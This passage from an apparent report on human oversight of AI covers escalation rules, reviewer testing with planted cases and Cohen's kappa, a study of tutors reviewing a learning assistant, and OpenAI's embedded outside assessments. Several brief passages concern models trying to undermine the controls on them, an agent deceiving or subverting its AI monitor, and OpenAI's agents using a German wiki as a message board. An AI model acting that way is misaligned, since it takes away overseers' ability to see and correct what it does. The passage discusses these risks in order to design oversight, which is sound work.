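Systematic oversight would also require written escalation rules that set out which cases a first reader passes on, to whom, and how quickly. The rules should cover disagreement too, since the OpenAI employees who wanted to report Jesse Van Rootselaar had no outside body to turn to when managers decided against it. Whenever a manager rejects a reviewer's recommendation to call the police, the company could send the case within a day to a second decision-maker outside that manager's team.

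Staffing should match the measured number of flags each hour, including the busiest hours. The company needs reviewers it can call in during a surge, or a rule for which flags can wait.

Someone on duty also needs the authority to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether an overseer is able to act from whether the action is workable. Ability includes permission, skill and willingness, while workability depends on the action's cost and the harm a mistaken intervention could do. A night-shift reviewer may have permission to switch off a feature that millions of people use but be afraid to do it. Smaller steps, such as pausing one account or tool, would help, as would a written promise not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith.

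For each case, the reviewer should record what they saw, which version of the software flagged it, what they decided and why, and whether a colleague disagreed. With these records, a company can reopen old cases when its rules change. OpenAI evidently did not reopen Van Rootselaar's case.

Users who lose their accounts need to be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Nobody appeals a missed threat, so the company also needs a second reviewer to recheck some dismissed flags, and a way for relatives or teachers to report concerns.

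Outside auditors then check whether all this happens. Manheim and Homewood explain that a company cannot do this alone because it has an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them. For the same reason, they see a strong case against leaving accidents undisclosed and against no-fault settlements where review after the event is the only safeguard.

The last requirement is a duty to act on incident reports. Each report, including those on near misses, should lead to a changed rule or a written reason for keeping the old one. New uses of the system should prompt the same review. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone inside can take over, which fails when the only passengers are children.

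### Writing the arrangement down

Gaube and colleagues have designed a template for documenting oversight. Its first part describes what the AI system is for, how it can fail, who uses it and under what rules. The second covers the people who oversee it, their tools, their authority and the organization around them. The third sets out how they monitor the system, assess a risk, decide and intervene. An organization completes the second and third parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

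The table applies a shortened version to the review of flagged chats. The middle column is a suggestion for any chatbot company, and the last column shows what OpenAI has made public.

| Part of the template | Possible entry | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risks | Answer users' questions; risks include violence, self-harm, delusion and mistaken police reports | The main types of harm it looks for |
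| Tools and how they fail | Software flags chats; it may miss threats that build up slowly | The types of tool, but not their accuracy |
| People and authority | Reviewers can ban; a named senior person decides on referrals | Reviewers' powers, but not who makes the final decision |
| Organization | Staff per shift, longest acceptable wait, links to customer support | No staffing or waiting times |
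| Monitoring | Continuous, with extra staff when flags exceed a set number | That software scans and people review |
| Assessment and decision | Written criteria, with a recorded reason for each decision | A general test, but not the full criteria |
| Intervention | Dismiss, ban, alert a contact or report to police | Most of these options |

Filling in the middle column exposes gaps before anyone measures anything. For example, a company that can't name its longest acceptable wait has probably never chosen one. Gaube and colleagues found similar gaps when they tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, two people were formally responsible for oversight, and writing down their roles revealed a risk that each would leave the work to the other. These trials, which the template's designers ran themselves, show that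 people can use the template and learn from it, but not that it prevents harm.

Manheim and Homewood offer a shorter form with seven entries for each safeguard: its name, its timing and type, the risks it addresses, the human involvement, the conditions it depends on, how it could fail, and when someone will review it. The last three would have helped Waymo, whose rule for dark traffic lights no longer suited its larger fleet by the time of the San Francisco blackout.

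Manheim and Homewood's five-level maturity scale, which they adapted from one at Microsoft, grades how far an organization achieves the aims of supervision, whereas their template describes the arrangement itself. OpenAI's chat review is probably above the lowest level, since the company has named the harms it looks for. But Manheim and Homewood also expect a developer to argue that its safeguards are sufficient for the risk, in documents that the public or outside reviewers can examine. They warn that claims of oversight without this are indistinguishable from "performative safety-washing". OpenAI has described its process but has not published the measurements that such an argument would need.

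### Testing the reviewers

A company can train and certify its reviewers and still not know how many threats they miss. It can find out by planting test cases. Staff outside the review team write conversations, experts agree on how reviewers should handle each one, and the company secretly adds them to the ordinary queue.

Suppose reviewers catch 170 of 200 planted threats, a detection rate of 85 percent. The true rate may differ because 200 cases are only a sample. The standard error is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200, or about 0.025. Doubling that gives a margin of about 5 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level, so the true rate is probably between 80 and 90 percent.

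A reviewer who catches 17 of 20 planted threats scores 85 percent, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is too wide to justify a bonus or a warning. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases. The company should also plant harmless cases, such as a novelist's murder scene, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by escalating everything.

When threats are very rare, checking unflagged chats at random is an impractical way to find the ones the software missed. In the earlier ChatGPT example, the software missed 10 threats among a billion chats, so a reviewer would need to read about 100 million unflagged chats to find one. Sending test conversations that contain threats through the whole system avoids this problem. If the software flags 90 percent of them and reviewers catch 85 percent of those flagged, the system catches 76.5 percent (0.90 × 0.85).

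Becker and colleagues found that planted cases mainly help people find similar ones, so the company would have to keep changing the planted cases and add new ones after each incident.

Consistency needs a different test, in which two reviewers judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose each escalates 10 percent of cases and they agree on 90 percent. That sounds good, but most of the agreement could be luck. Two people who escalated 10 percent of cases at random would both escalate 1 percent and both dismiss 81 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

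kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two reviewers each escalate 100 of the same 1,000 cases but have only 50 escalations in common, half of the users whose cases one reviewer escalated would have had a different outcome with the other.

A low kappa doesn't show which reviewer is wrong, and kappa can be high even when both reviewers make the same mistake, such as applying a rule that is too narrow. A company therefore needs planted cases as well as double reading, and someone to decide the right answers for both.

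### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed overseers who had no such standard. These were eight tutors on a university statistics course, who reviewed anonymized chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over three months, too many for anyone to review as they happened. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, pointing out where the assistant should have behaved differently. Students knew about the reviews and could opt out.

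A researcher sat in on 12 weekly meetings, and the team gave the tutors four questionnaires and held workshops in weeks 6 and 12. At the first workshop, tutors called the work "tiring" and "boring." They had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but they did not know whether their comments changed anything. In week 9, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
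|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by length and other features | Seven of the eight valued the control |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors show a chat to one another, with a comment | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | They wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Marked a chat to return to | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to seek advice |
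| Student messaging | Sent a one-way message to a student | Some used it to correct mistakes more directly |
| New assistant behavior | Revised the assistant's instructions using tutors' comments | The work's purpose became clearer, but one revision was not enough |

All but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. However, the same number rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so, despite praising peer sharing in the workshop. The researchers suggest that the new feature made tutors notice how little contact the work involved. Doubts persisted about whether the tutors' comments mattered.

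Only eight people used the new interface, for about three weeks and with no comparison group, so the study cannot show that the changes caused these results. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. The popular filter could make oversight worse, because tutors who pick the most interesting chats may never open dull ones that contain errors. A company could let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

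Tutors had no common standard for reviewing chats. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. Tutors asked for shared guidance, partly because they wanted to be fair. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show reviewers where they disagree, but someone in charge has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, whoever opens the conversation decides which standard to apply.

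### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Managers who set the standard also need someone to check them. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its first "embedded" assessments, in which outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study or test the behavior of AI models.

Earlier outside testing gave assessors less independence. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Outside assessors also often saw only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.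 It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every system in use.

Each organization has its own assignment. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone could detect such attempts, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyze how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

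Transluce has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how OpenAI tests models for deception and similar behavior. They can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and read models' unedited reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment, controls its own report, and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused.

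OpenAI keeps considerable power, though. It approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

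In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

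By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were in a dispute over the scope of the assignment. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training." OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Apollo's right to describe the limits of its assessment in public is already useful, because outsiders might otherwise have mistaken a narrow assessment for a full one.

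OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles it issued in September, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is reasonable for a security weakness that criminals could exploit, provided it has a fixed end. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

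These assessments focus on models, their training and the systems that monitor them. None of the announced assignments covers the people who read flagged chats or the managers who decide whether to call the police. An audit of their work would need a random sample of closed cases, every case where staff disagreed, and the results of planted tests. Auditors could begin with OpenAI's decisions not to refer cases to the police.

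### Cost, privacy and scale

Reviewers would cost more than the measurements. Reviewing 200 planted cases at five minutes each takes less than 17 hours, while the 208 reviewers in the earlier example would cost about $21 million a year if each cost $100,000, an invented figure. OpenAI's search of its agents' records, at over $500,000 a day, costs that much within six weeks. Companies may object to the expense, but a large company can afford both the reviewers and such a search, and a thorough search after an incident is no cheaper than finding the problem earlier.

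The objection is stronger for small companies and low-risk products. Manheim and Homewood accept that some systems need little or no oversight and suggest the text game AI Dungeon is arguably one. They want developers to state this openly and defend it, because "it's only entertainment" is an easy excuse. A small company could reasonably complete a one-page form and spend its money on the few cases that could seriously hurt someone.

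Privacy is harder to reconcile with oversight, because more careful review can mean more people read private conversations. Planted cases avoid this because they involve no real user, and auditors can often work with names and other identifying details removed. Double reading exposes a chat to one more person, so a company should limit it to a sample.

OpenAI has previewed a more ambitious answer, Private Safety Processing, for customers with the strictest privacy requirements. Its software looks for signs of serious abuse without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content, discards the data afterwards, and keeps only narrowly defined signals about what it found. This protects privacy well, but nobody at OpenAI can read the conversation to check whether a signal is a false alarm, as most flags were in the earlier example. A company should not report anyone to the police based on a signal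 it cannot check, so it would have to either ask the customer to investigate or respond only in ways that are easily reversed.

Another objection is that people cannot keep up with AI systems at all. Manheim and Homewood partly agree, arguing that people cannot meaningfully oversee language models' code changes in real time when the software is complex, because even the programmers working on it often cannot predict a change's effects.

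But people can oversee a system without watching everything it does. The tutors skipped most of the chats, and Waymo's assistants respond only when a car sends a request. People can also write the rules, judge difficult cases and examine samples. Where a system acts too fast for this kind of oversight and the damage would be permanent, the company has to rely on programmed limits, such as denying an agent any password it does not need. If neither people nor limits can reduce the risk enough, the company cannot justify that use of the system.

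### AI monitors as first-line reviewers

Another proposal is to have AI systems do the first reading and have people review what remains. Jotautaitė (2026) writes in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors built from developers' own models are already the main oversight of the agents those companies use internally.

An AI monitor could greatly reduce the number of chats people must review while keeping most of the real threats. At the medium threshold, the ChatGPT screening software flagged 90 real threats and about 100,000 harmless chats, enough to occupy 208 reviewers. Suppose an AI monitor read every flag, kept 95 percent of the real threats and dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms. These rates are invented, but a company could measure the real ones. People would then receive about 86 threats and 1,000 harmless chats, which two or three reviewers could handle.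 Raising the software's threshold to cut the workload that far would have kept only 60 of the threats.

The danger is that the monitor would wrongly dismiss four or five threats among some 99,000 closed cases. A person who reread a random 1,000 of those cases would have less than a one in 20 chance of finding any. If the missed threats share a feature, such as a dialect or a kind of delusion, the monitor will keep failing the same people. Planted cases are again the practical way to test for this, as long as they include many kinds of user and situation.

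An agent might also try to deceive its monitor, and a monitor built from the same model could share the agent's blind spots. Jotautaitė therefore proposes that evaluators test whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident. OpenAI has already had METR stress-test its monitoring, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment.

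An AI monitor should be allowed to take over first-line review once it does better than people on the same planted cases, including the rare and serious ones. People should still decide on bans and police reports. They should read the conversation itself before they see the monitor's verdict, because a reviewer who sees only a summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

### What community moderators would need

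Much of this scheme assumes an employer that can assign shifts. Volunteer moderators have different needs, and the first is a veto over AI features that a platform adds to their pages. A setting to turn off AI answers would have let r/FamilyMedicine's moderators respond to the AI's advice about kratom themselves. The veto should not extend to features that handle spam or violent threats, which Reddit is better placed to stop.

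Volunteers also need to know the reason behind each automated removal and the tested error rate of any AI detector they are offered, and they need a button that sends a dangerous AI answer to someone who can delete it. Two moderators can check in an evening, at no cost, whether their confidence is justified by separately judging the same 100 suspected AI posts and comparing answers.

Pay is the most difficult of the three. Volunteers can't be required to turn up, so paying people would make coverage more reliable on Wikipedia, where three people placed most of the AI warning banners. But moderators who depend on a platform for their income may be less willing to oppose it. A sensible compromise is to pay for defined work, such as cleaning up after a company's product, and leave rule-making to volunteers. Wiki Education already pays staff to repair articles without giving them control over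 Wikipedia's policies.

The moderators of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board needed a contact at OpenAI who could stop the agents. A veto over features would have been useless to them, since they had never adopted any. It would also have been fair for OpenAI to pay for the clean-up.
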